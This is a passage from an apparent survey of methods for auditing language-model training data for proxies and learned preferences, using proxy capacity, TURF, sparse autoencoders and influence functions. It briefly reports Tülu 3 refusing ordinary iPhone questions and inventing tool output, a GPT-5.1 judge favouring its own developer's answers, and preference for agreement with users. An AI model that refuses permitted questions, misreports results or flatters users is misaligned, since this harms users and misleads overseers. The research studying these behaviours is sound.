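An average over the whole dataset can hide a rare but revealing feature. Suppose a phrase occurs in 20 of A's answers and one of B's. Using the phrase to tell A's answers from B's gives a balanced error of 0.49, almost as bad as guessing, yet 95 percent of the answers with the phrase come from A.

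Sharma's test of proxy capacity, published in November 2026, addresses this problem by looking only at a feature's most revealing value or range of values. The auditor finds the largest share of group members at any value and compares it with a threshold:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ).

This time π is the group's share of the whole dataset. B, the Bayes factor, is how many times as common the value must be inside the group as outside it for the feature to count as a proxy. Sharma's examples mostly use B = 19, which gives a threshold of 0.95 when the group makes up half the data. The phrase narrowly counts as a proxy for the source because it is 20 times as common in A, while the summary is three times as common and doesn't count.

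Fixing B instead of the share makes the test equally strict for groups of different sizes. A flat 95 percent threshold on the share would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for a group that makes up 3 percent of the data, but only 4.75 for one that makes up 80 percent.

In simulated data, Sharma took a rare value, present in 1 percent of records, and made it increasingly predictive of membership in a group. At the strongest setting, 92 percent of the records with that value belonged to the group, but the AUC was only 0.51 and the mutual information 0.014. A similar problem occurs in the Adult income data, where being from the United States has higher mutual information with the "Asian-Pacific Islander" category than being from China, India or Vietnam, although of the four, only the last three indicate membership.

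Proxy capacity has the opposite weakness: it misses weak cues that add up. If each music answer is 1.2 times as likely to come from one kind of author as from another, the largest share is about 55 percent, too low for any sensible threshold to flag. A classifier that reads a hundred of the answers together could still identify the kind of author. An auditor of text therefore needs both tests, one for rare but revealing features and the other for weak cues. The search for rare features also produces false positives, because a phrase that occurs only 21 times may match one kind of author by chance. Sharma recommends confidence intervals and a correction for the number of values checked, which becomes strict when an auditor searches very many features.

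### Three substitutes for the missing label

Each of these measures compares a feature with a label, so an auditor of text needs something to use in place of the preference.

One possible label is the dataset that an example came from, which developers usually know exactly and can record with no extra work. Murray and colleagues used it to examine the training data of Tülu 3, where 23 percent of the prompts in one maths dataset contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 percent in the other maths datasets. Despite this difference, using LaTeX to guess the source gives an unimpressive balanced error of 0.385. However, any two datasets differ in many harmless ways, so a good classifier will nearly always tell them apart, and its success does not show that either dataset carries a preference.

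For preference data, the auditor can use the annotator's choice as the label. Every pair has one, and training acts on it directly, so training rewards features that predict it. But the choices show only what annotators liked about the answers in the data, not whether the model learned the same preference or applies it to other subjects.

The trained model's behaviour is the closest substitute for the preference, so the auditor starts with an answer that shows the behaviour and looks for training examples that resemble it. This method requires a finished model and a behaviour visible in a single answer, and some of the resemblances will be coincidences.

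### Tracing a failure to the data with TURF

TURF, the companion to the SURF search tool, uses the third kind of label. Murray and colleagues applied it to the roughly 940,000 examples used to fine-tune Tülu 3. The preparation is the same whatever failure the auditor wants to explain:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions (attributes) of each prompt and ten of each response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples".
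2. A second model converts every attribute into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar attributes have similar lists.
3. An algorithm sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. "Informal tone" and "casual register" end up in the same one. The response attributes stay separate.

The researchers had first tried embedding whole prompts, but this mixed up subject and style. Short attributes kept the two apart.

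The auditor then supplies a prompt and the faulty response. In one example, the user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model writes a long answer full of code. TURF looks for the cause in four steps:

1. One judge lists ten attributes of the response without knowing what was wrong with it. Another judge, who does know, picks the three most responsible for the failure. A single judge who knew the fault tended to give empty descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".
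2. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs among the prompts that go with those responses.
4. It matches the attributes of the faulty prompt to their nearest clusters. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

For the mergesort prompt, the cluster for mentioning a programming concept had 847 hits, the one for mentioning Python had 312, and the one for being in Korean had 3. The model had apparently learned to answer questions about programming with code, even when the user didn't ask for any.

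SURF also found that Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code in response to prompts with formal vocabulary, including a question about language. TURF traced this to coding datasets, which accounted for 831 of 1,000 hits and whose prompts used the same elaborate style. "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses come from a single coding dataset, codealpaca. No example explicitly defines formal English as a request for code, but the two often occur together in this data.

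The hit count can mislead because TURF does not adjust it for how common the cluster is in the training data. A cluster that covered most of the training prompts would get many hits for almost any failure. Tülu 3 also misattributes other companies' models to Ai2, its own developer, and TURF traced this to a cluster of questions about who created a model, which had only 212 hits. But the training data has just 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity, so that cluster is roughly 900 times as common among the matches as in the full data. If, say, a tenth of all prompts used elaborate vocabulary, the 831 hits would be only about eight times the expected number. Dividing each count by the cluster's overall frequency would give something much closer to Sharma's Bayes factor.

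Some causes can be found without such a tool. Tülu 3 refused to answer ordinary questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples of refusals to give technical details of that phone. The model also tends to end its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". That pattern occurs in more than 100,000 training examples, and 93 percent of the responses to problems numbered "1." and "2." contain the phrase. For some of these cases, Murray and colleagues retrained models or edited prompts to check that the feature affected the model's behaviour.

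Like SURF, TURF is less suited to studying a shift in a model's attitude, because it needs a response with an identifiable fault. It can also match only attributes that a language model can describe, so it would find nothing in the lists of numbers from a teacher model that prefers owls. TURF searches only fine-tuning examples, so it could not find the source of a habit that began in reinforcement learning. Later training also strengthened some of Tülu 3's habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern.

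### OpenAI's search for the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but did not consider this especially alarming at the time.

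The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions per response were about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere, far above Sharma's illustrative threshold of 19.

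This did not show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and could have produced some goblins by itself. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine the models' outputs from reinforcement learning and compare those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

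Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But it can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style around it. A playful answer is more likely to mention a goblin and also more likely to score well on a reward for playfulness, so the goblins may have been incidental to the score. The 76.2 percent figure is also hard to judge because OpenAI reports neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in scores. It could mean 16 datasets out of 21 or 160 out of 210.

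The habit then spread beyond the personality for which it was rewarded. OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop made this worse. The reward favoured a playful style, some high-scoring answers mentioned goblins, and the model wrote more of them. Developers then reused the model's answers as fine-tuning data, which made the next model even more likely to mention goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", as well as suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

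OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing the creature words. Creature mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after Nerdy was retired. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt to suppress such mentions.

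The explanation is convincing, although OpenAI does not report training a model without the reward for comparison. The relevant outputs were unusually easy to find because a word search could pick out mentions of goblins. No single word identifies a preference for lower capital taxes, so an auditor would have to score each output for its politics before checking whether the reward favoured one side, and errors in that scoring would make the result less reliable.

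### Sparse autoencoders and what annotators reward

The auditor can search preference data for rewarded features without guessing them in advance. Single features that are easy to measure often explain little about which answer was preferred. In the dataset studied in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), for example, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and no single feature reliably separated the two.

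A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks a long list of numbers into a few components that people can interpret. Its first part, the encoder, turns the list x into a list of features f, most of which are zero. The second part, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are numbers that training adjusts to make the following total as small as possible:

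|x − x̂|² + α(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt list. The second is a penalty for using features, and α sets its strength. Because the penalty leads the network to use only a few features at a time, each feature tends to represent one recognisable thing.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues applied a variant of this method to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They took x to be the embedding of one answer minus the embedding of the other, so the features describe how the two answers differ. Each autoencoder had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. For each feature, a language model read five pairs that strongly activated it and described how the answers differed. Another model then checked the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers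 kept only the features whose descriptions passed this check.

This step doesn't use the annotators' choices. It identifies what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between answers that a model could learn anything about from a dataset. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries, one model wrote all the answers to each prompt and was instructed to vary the values. Those answers differed more in content. An auditor who has no list of possible preferences could use these differences as a first draft.

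The final step estimates which differences the annotators rewarded:

Pr(first answer chosen) = σ(a + βz + γℓ),

where z is the value of one feature, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts the total into a probability. The table gives the estimated change in an answer's chance of winning when it has the feature, with length held constant. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, collects votes from visitors to a public website, HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of crdworkers' choices, and the Reddit data comes from users' votes.

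| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, with no criticism | +12 |
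| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The sustainability result shows how preference data could produce an attitude that no annotator holds. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators were reasonably marking down off-topic answers. A model trained on their choices might learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant, although the researchers raise this only as a risk.

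The LMArena result is more worrying because many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and voters often preferred the answer that complied. *EvalTree* (2025) found a similar pattern in pairs where an automated tool flagged only one answer as toxic. Voters chose the toxic answer 50.9 percent of the time and the other answer 28 percent, and the rest were ties. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. This raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing gives 25, and did not lower its other scores. That is good evidence that the feature had identified pairs that affect training.

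The datasets also conflict. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets. An auditor who examined only the mixture might find no preference for or against jokes, even though a model could learn to joke in contexts that resemble Reddit or LMArena.

### What language-model judges reward

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) audits three models in a similar way, because models increasingly do the annotators' job. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each judged 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already judged, taken from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. All three models favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards answers that stressed flexibility and accepting uncertainty. People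 were also more tolerant than the models of answers that treated a difficulty as a chance for personal growth instead of responding with empathy. Claude and GPT-5.1 favoured answers that fulfilled harmful requests less than people did, by about six percentage points.

GPT-5.1 chose answers written by OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people did not, the two answers also differed in whether they fulfilled a harmful request. Part of the gap may therefore come from GPT-5.1's caution about harmful requests rather than from favouritism towards OpenAI's models.

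On Reddit questions about law and academic life, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. It preferred longer, more formal academic advice, and it favored legal advice that recommended lawsuits or surveillance equipment less than Reddit users did. A developer who replaced human raters with GPT-5.1 would train on different preferences, even if the instructions to raters stayed the same.

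The readable features capture only part of what drives these judgments. Of the 32 features from the sparse autoencoder, 18 had descriptions that passed the check, and the full set predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a network trained to predict those choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six were interpretable. The comparison is slightly unfair, since that network also saw the prompts. Even so, an auditor should assume that a list of clearly described features omits much of the judge's preferences. The same is true of the human data, where Movva and colleagues' features had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model.

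### Agreement with the user

An auditor who suspects a particular feature can measure it directly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agreement with the user. A language model scored answers from three datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and also judged whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

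| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

The gaps are small, and many of the positive ones come from cases where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data does not support the simple explanation that people reward flattery.

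They also point out that training on a dataset full of valid claims could reward agreement because the claims are right, yet still teach a model to favor agreement itself. If most users in the data are right, agreement is a good proxy for accuracy, and the model may keep agreeing when a user is wrong. Including enough mistaken claims in the data would weaken the connection between agreement and accuracy.

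A judge's written instructions can introduce the same pressure. The researchers chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with emphasis than with suppression. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows what badly chosen instructions can do rather than what a typical judge does.

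### Which rewarded features a model takes up

A preference dataset may reward dozens of features, and a model may not learn them all equally. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what a model learns by using sparse autoencoders to break down its activations, rather than differences between texts. They froze two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and trained a small adapter on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. The adapter could change the model's behaviour only by turning the autoencoder's features up or down, so the researchers could see which ones it used.

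In both models, it relied more on features for style, such as lists and punctuation, and less on features for concepts such as honesty and safety. The training loss measures how poorly the model separates preferred from rejected answers. In the smaller model, blocking its changes to the style features raised this loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while blocking its changes to the honesty and safety features raised it only to 2.63. The larger model showed the same pattern less strongly.

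The finding fits LMArena voters' preference for headings and lists, and it suggests that formatting can serve as a proxy for quality. But the adapter is a crude substitute for ordinary training. It cut the larger model's score on a set of school maths problems from 76 percent to zero, while the same model with ordinary preference training scored 78 percent.

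## Testing whether a correlated feature causes the preference

OpenAI's reward for a nerdy personality may have favoured the word "goblin" itself or just the playful style around it, and the correlation fits both explanations. If the reward favoured the word, replacing "goblin" with a duller word throughout the training data would end the habit. If it favoured the style, the model would probably stay playful after the replacement and might take up some other creature.

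Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, illustrate this difficulty with a dispute over admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department they did slightly better than men. That clears the university only if department choice is an acceptable reason for the gap, which can't be determined from the admission figures. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, even after someone has decided which reasons are acceptable, no test based only on the joint statistics of attribute, features, outcomes and predictions can always determine whether the attribute affects the predictions by some other route. Different causal arrangements can produce identical statistics, so an auditor has to look inside the model, or change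 something and see what happens.

### Proxy use inside a model

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside. They split a program into an intermediate computation and the rest of the program, which takes the result of that computation as an input. The program has proxy use of an attribute Z if, for some split, the intermediate result X both tracks Z and affects the output:

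association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] ÷ H(X, Z) ≥ ε,

influence = Pr[output with a person's own X ≠ output with a random person's X] ≥ δ.

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The association is 1 if X and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent. To measure influence, the auditor replaces one person's X with another person's and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The auditor chooses the thresholds ε and δ.

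Their running example is a retailer that infers pregnancy from purchases such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion. Suppose half the customers are pregnant, all of them buy both products, no one else does, and half of each group look at adverts. To hide this inference, the retailer sends baby adverts to the pregnant customers who look at adverts and to the other customers who don't. Half of each group gets the adverts, so a disparate impact test finds no disparity. But the program's check for the two products has an association of 1 with pregnancy, and replacing a customer's result on that check with a random customer's changes the advertising decision half the time, so the check's influence is 0.5.

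A proxy and the attribute it stands for must each predict the other, because a rich enough set of inputs will predict almost any attribute. A customer's whole purchase history predicts pregnancy, but knowing that a customer is pregnant isn't enough to predict everything they bought, so using the history doesn't necessarily mean using a proxy for pregnancy.

The auditor needs the program's code for this, and Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based on inputs and outputs alone can satisfy four modest requirements. One requirement is that replacing an input with a computation that predicts it perfectly should not change the verdict. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* proves a related theorem that, whenever a proxy exists, two decision rules can agree about every person who could exist even though only one of them depends on the protected attribute.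 In the German credit data, for example, no single woman borrows to buy a car, so "single car buyer" and "single male car buyer" pick out the same applicants.

Checking every sub-computation is too slow for large models. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, make the search efficient for models of the form Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. A component of such a model keeps a fraction αᵢ, between 0 and 1, of each term:

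P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ,

association = Cov(P, Z)² ÷ [Var(P) Var(Z)], influence = Var(P) ÷ Var(Ŷ).

The fractions matter because a proxy can be hidden among inputs that partly cancel out. Let Z and N be independent with variance 1, and let the model be X₁ + X₂, where X₁ = Z + N and X₂ = −2N. Both X₁ and the full model have an association of 0.5 with Z. But the component X₁ + ½X₂ equals Z, so it has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5. Although there are infinitely many components to check, the search reduces to a second-order cone program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

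The nearest equivalent of a component in a language model is a direction in its activations, since the model is not a short sum of terms. Blank and colleagues tested something close to proxy use when they removed the steering vector for a trait from a teacher model's activations. This kind of test can show how a finished model produces a preference, but not which training examples were responsible.

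### Interventions on the proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination by what happens when someone changes the proxy. They write do(P = p) for setting the proxy P to the value p by hand, whatever would normally determine it. A predictor R has no proxy discrimination based on P if

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

To intervene on a proxy P such as a first name, an auditor changes the name on an application and leaves the rest of the form alone. Comparing applicants who happen to have different values of P doesn't isolate the effect of P, since those applicants differ in other ways too. Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on the proxy because a name is easy to change, whereas nobody can assign race or gender at random, or even say clearly what doing so would mean.

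A small linear model shows why deleting the proxy may not be enough. Let A be the protected attribute, and let the proxy P influence another feature, X:

X = bA + cP + noise, R = uP + vX.

Setting P to p gives

R = (u + vc)p + v(bA + noise),

so the proxy has no effect only if u = −vc. Deleting P from the inputs makes u zero, but the proxy still acts through X unless c is also zero. If c is 2 and v is 3, the predictor has to see P and give it a weight of −6. An auditor who strips the most visible form of a cue from a training set can run into the same problem, because the cue may have shaped other features that remain.

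Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable resolving if the attribute influences it in a way that one accepts as non-discriminatory. Department choice at Berkeley might be one such variable. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path leads to it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable. This is stricter than the proxy definition, which allows every path except those through a named proxy. The stricter definition suits language models better, since an auditor rarely starts with a list of proxies. If training on accurate medical answers makes a model more dismissive of homeopathy, a developer could reasonably treat medical knowledge as resolving, but that wouldn't justify a change in the model's views on taxation.

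Yeom and colleagues also let an auditor exempt one input as a business necessity, but they don't need a causal model because they treat any association with the attribute as suspicious. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that the criteria Kilbertus and colleagues use require a valid causal graph, which is partly a set of assumptions.

### Counterfactual fairness

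Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask a question about each individual: would the prediction have been the same if this person had belonged to another group? Let U be the background factors that the data doesn't record. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every prediction y and every alternative a′,

Counterfactual fairness requires that, for a case with observed features X = x and A = a, changing A to a′ while keeping the same background variables U leaves the probability of each prediction y unchanged: Pr(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

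Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose liking for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, U is aggressiveness, and the accident rate equals U. For a driver with A = 1 and X = 3, the calculation has three steps:

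1. Infer the background factors from the evidence, which gives U = 2.
2. Set A to 0 and leave U unchanged.
3. Recalculate what depends on A, which gives X = 2.

A price based on X alone would fall, so it is unfair to this driver, while a price based on X − A would stay at 2. The insurer therefore needs to record race to price fairly, contrary to fairness through unawareness.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the definition implicitly assumes a person's other features stay the same when the category changes. This objection is too strong, because features that depend on the attribute do change, as the red car example shows. But the background factors stay fixed, and the insurer must know the equations that connect all these variables. Kusner and colleagues themselves call this a strong assumption.

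### The causal graph of a curated dataset

For a language model, the graph has to include the person who assembled the training data. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose one. Let C be the curator's choice of how to make the dataset, T the task the data is meant to teach, and S a cue that comes along with it, such as the persona or slant of the writing:

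C → T → fine-tuned model → answers,

C → S → fine-tuned model → answers.

The task and the cue have a common cause, so they are correlated in the data even if they are unrelated elsewhere. In the insecure code experiment, the curator asked for code with hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example trained the model to write vulnerable code and also carried signs of malice.

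The lender's causal graph starts with race, whereas this one ends with the trained model's preference. The useful intervention is therefore to change the cue. This is closer to Kilbertus's test, which intervenes on the proxy, than to Kusner's, which changes the protected attribute.

The graph also shows why an auditor may learn nothing from comparing examples within the dataset. If every example has both T and S, no statistic can separate their effects. The auditor then has to compare it with another dataset, such as the one in which users explicitly request insecure code. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe this dataset as the same code with an educational framing, so T stays fixed while S changes.

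To explain why a cue affects unrelated topics, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the model's answer as a mixture over personas:

Pr(answer | prompt) = Σ Pr(answer | prompt, persona) × Pr(persona | prompt).

Fine-tuning on examples that share a persona makes that persona more likely for every prompt, including prompts on subjects the data didn't cover. This is another form of the persona account, and the evidence against a strong version of that account also applies here.

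They also tested the idea on politics, with posts that people had written on Reddit. GPT-4o classified the political lean of 16,358 documents about finance. The researchers then combined all 2,385 right-leaning ones with 1,022 neutral ones and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the mixture. On subjects such as healthcare, immigration and gun control, the probability of a right-leaning response rose from 0.336 to 0.473. Here the curators chose the slant deliberately, so they knew what S was. But they did not compare this model with one trained only on neutral posts, and the quality of its financial advice fell from 1.69 to 0.77 on a five-point scale. Some of the shift may come from imitating Reddit in general. (The same paper proposes a repair, which the section on removing cues covers.)

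### Why the fairness tools break down on text

The fairness definitions assume that someone can write down how each variable depends on the others. An economist could at least attempt this for a credit dataset with 20 columns, but no one can do so for a paragraph, where tone, vocabulary, length and content all depend on one another.

They also assume that an intervention changes one variable at a time. An auditor can change a postcode alone, but can't do the same with a paragraph's tone. In Kondapally and colleagues' dialect test, each rewrite probably also altered the tweet's length, emphasis or apparent mood, and the models may have reacted to any of these. Sometimes the feature can't be separated from the content even in principle. When the wellness answers call properly chilled food "wholesome", the word is part of the voice but also slightly changes the claim.

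The same intervention can be carried out in many ways. An auditor could make an answer warmer by adding an exclamation mark, a compliment or a personal story, and each might have a different effect on the trained model. Testing only one of these rewrites doesn't show how warmth in general affects the model.

The last difference is what counts as an observation. A lender's model makes thousands of separate decisions, and changing one applicant's name does not affect the decisions about other applicants. In training, all the examples together produce one model, so changing the cue in 10,000 examples and retraining once gives a single observation of the effect.

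### Editing the prompt

Two kinds of experiment avoid these problems because they need no equations. The one that needs less compute edits the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Murray and colleagues used it to study a habit of Tülu 3. One of the model's maths datasets, numinamath, makes up 6.8 percent of its fine-tuning examples. LaTeX is unusually common in numinamath's prompts, and 65 percent of the dataset's responses use sympy, a Python module for symbolic mathematics. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so when it copies this style it may invent the module's output.

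Murray and colleagues took questions from another maths dataset and added LaTeX without changing their meaning, for instance by putting dollar signs around the numbers. The effect of the feature is then

effect = rate of the behaviour with the feature added − rate on the original prompts.

Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50 percent, and its accuracy fell because the results it invented were often wrong. Reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers had not removed the habit.

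A second experiment had a better control. Tülu 3's training data includes exercises in extracting information from a text, with headings such as "Context:" and one-word answers. The researchers gave 1,500 logical reasoning questions the same layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70 percent shorter on average, often a single word without any working, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed on the same questions. If the new layout had simply made the questions harder, Qwen2 should have done worse too.

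An edit can also have effects unrelated to the feature. Tülu 3 tends to deny that famous inventors invented things. Murray and colleagues tried placing other conversations before a question about an inventor, and all of them reduced the false denials, including one in which the assistant rejected a false claim. An auditor should therefore include a placebo edit of the same length, such as irrelevant text or harmless formatting.

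*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes rerunning a model without a piece of information as the reference standard for testing whether the model used it. The method assumes that removing the information leaves the task unchanged. This is easy to ensure for a user's suggestion but hard for a system prompt or conversation history. When pieces of information matter only in combination, each combination also needs its own test, so the number of tests grows quickly.

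Prompt edits have a more basic limit for explaining preferences. If a model leans left for every user, the prompt contains no trigger to remove. Even for the LaTeX habit, the link to numinamath is only a plausible inference from the contents of the data.

### Editing the data and retraining

The more expensive experiment changes the training data and trains a new model. The quantity of interest is

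effect = average behaviour of models trained with the cue − average behaviour of models trained without it,

where each average covers several training runs.

Murray and colleagues tested whether a correlated feature causes the false denials. Tülu 3's training data includes coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to challenge users' assumptions. About 250 of the prompts ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer says that Watt did not invent it. If asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the trained model may wrongly reply that Franklin did not invent it.

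The researchers trained models with different numbers of these examples, and with different numbers of new examples in which the answer accepts a true invention. Removing the rejections and adding acceptances each made the models deny fewer true inventions, and the models still rejected over 90 percent of the false ones in every case. Since both changes reduced the denials, this is strong evidence that the model had learned to react to the form of the question. Dropping the rest of coconot also reduced the denials, so the 250 examples were not the whole cause, and their effect depended on what else was in the mixture.

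A second experiment comes closer to a clean intervention because the researchers could delete "I hope it is correct" from the answers to two-part maths problems without changing the mathematics. Models trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it, so the phrase didn't come from their initial training on general text. When the researchers mixed examples with and without the phrase, how often the models used it depended on the proportion of each.

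Most cues are harder to remove than a closing sentence. When a cue runs through the whole answer, the auditor can replace the answer with one that keeps the task but changes the stance, as Graham and colleagues did with their three versions of each economics answer. Deleting whole examples is simpler, but it removes the task along with the cue and can have unexpected effects on the model's other answers. In one experiment on factual knowledge, removing sentences about Warsaw helped a model name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, because Warsaw was no longer a strong competing answer.

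Murray and colleagues ablated only the data used for fine-tuning on example answers. They did not rerun the later reinforcement learning, which can change a habit's strength. An ablation of fine-tuning data can therefore show where a habit came from but not how strong it will be in the finished model.

### Influence functions as a substitute for retraining

Retraining a model once for every suspicious example is infeasible when there are a million of them. Training data attribution is meant to estimate the results without retraining. The best-known method is the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017.

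Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the data. Now give one example z slightly more weight. The minimum moves, and so does any quantity f that depends on the weights, such as the log-probability of a left-leaning answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write the rate of change as

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

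∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, which measures how that loss changes with each weight, and ∇f(θ) is the gradient of f. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and its inverse accounts for weights moving further where the loss is flat. A positive influence means that giving z more weight in the training loss should increase f, and that deleting z should reduce f.

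A simple model has one parameter θ, the average of 100 numbers. The loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², so its gradient is θ − z and H is 1. If θ is 10 and z is 30, the influence of z on θ is 20. Deleting z changes its weight in the average loss by −1/100, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 0.2. It actually falls by 20/99, or about 0.202.

Language models meet few of the conditions that make this work. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before then, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Adjustments that make H invertible also change what the formula estimates. Even an exact answer might have limited use, because the effect of deleting one example can be smaller than the random variation between training runs, and may not reveal the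 combined effect of a group of examples.

H is also too large to use directly. For a model with 7 billion weights, it has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The crudest method ignores H and measures how similar the two gradients are. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate the curvature layer by layer using much smaller matrices.

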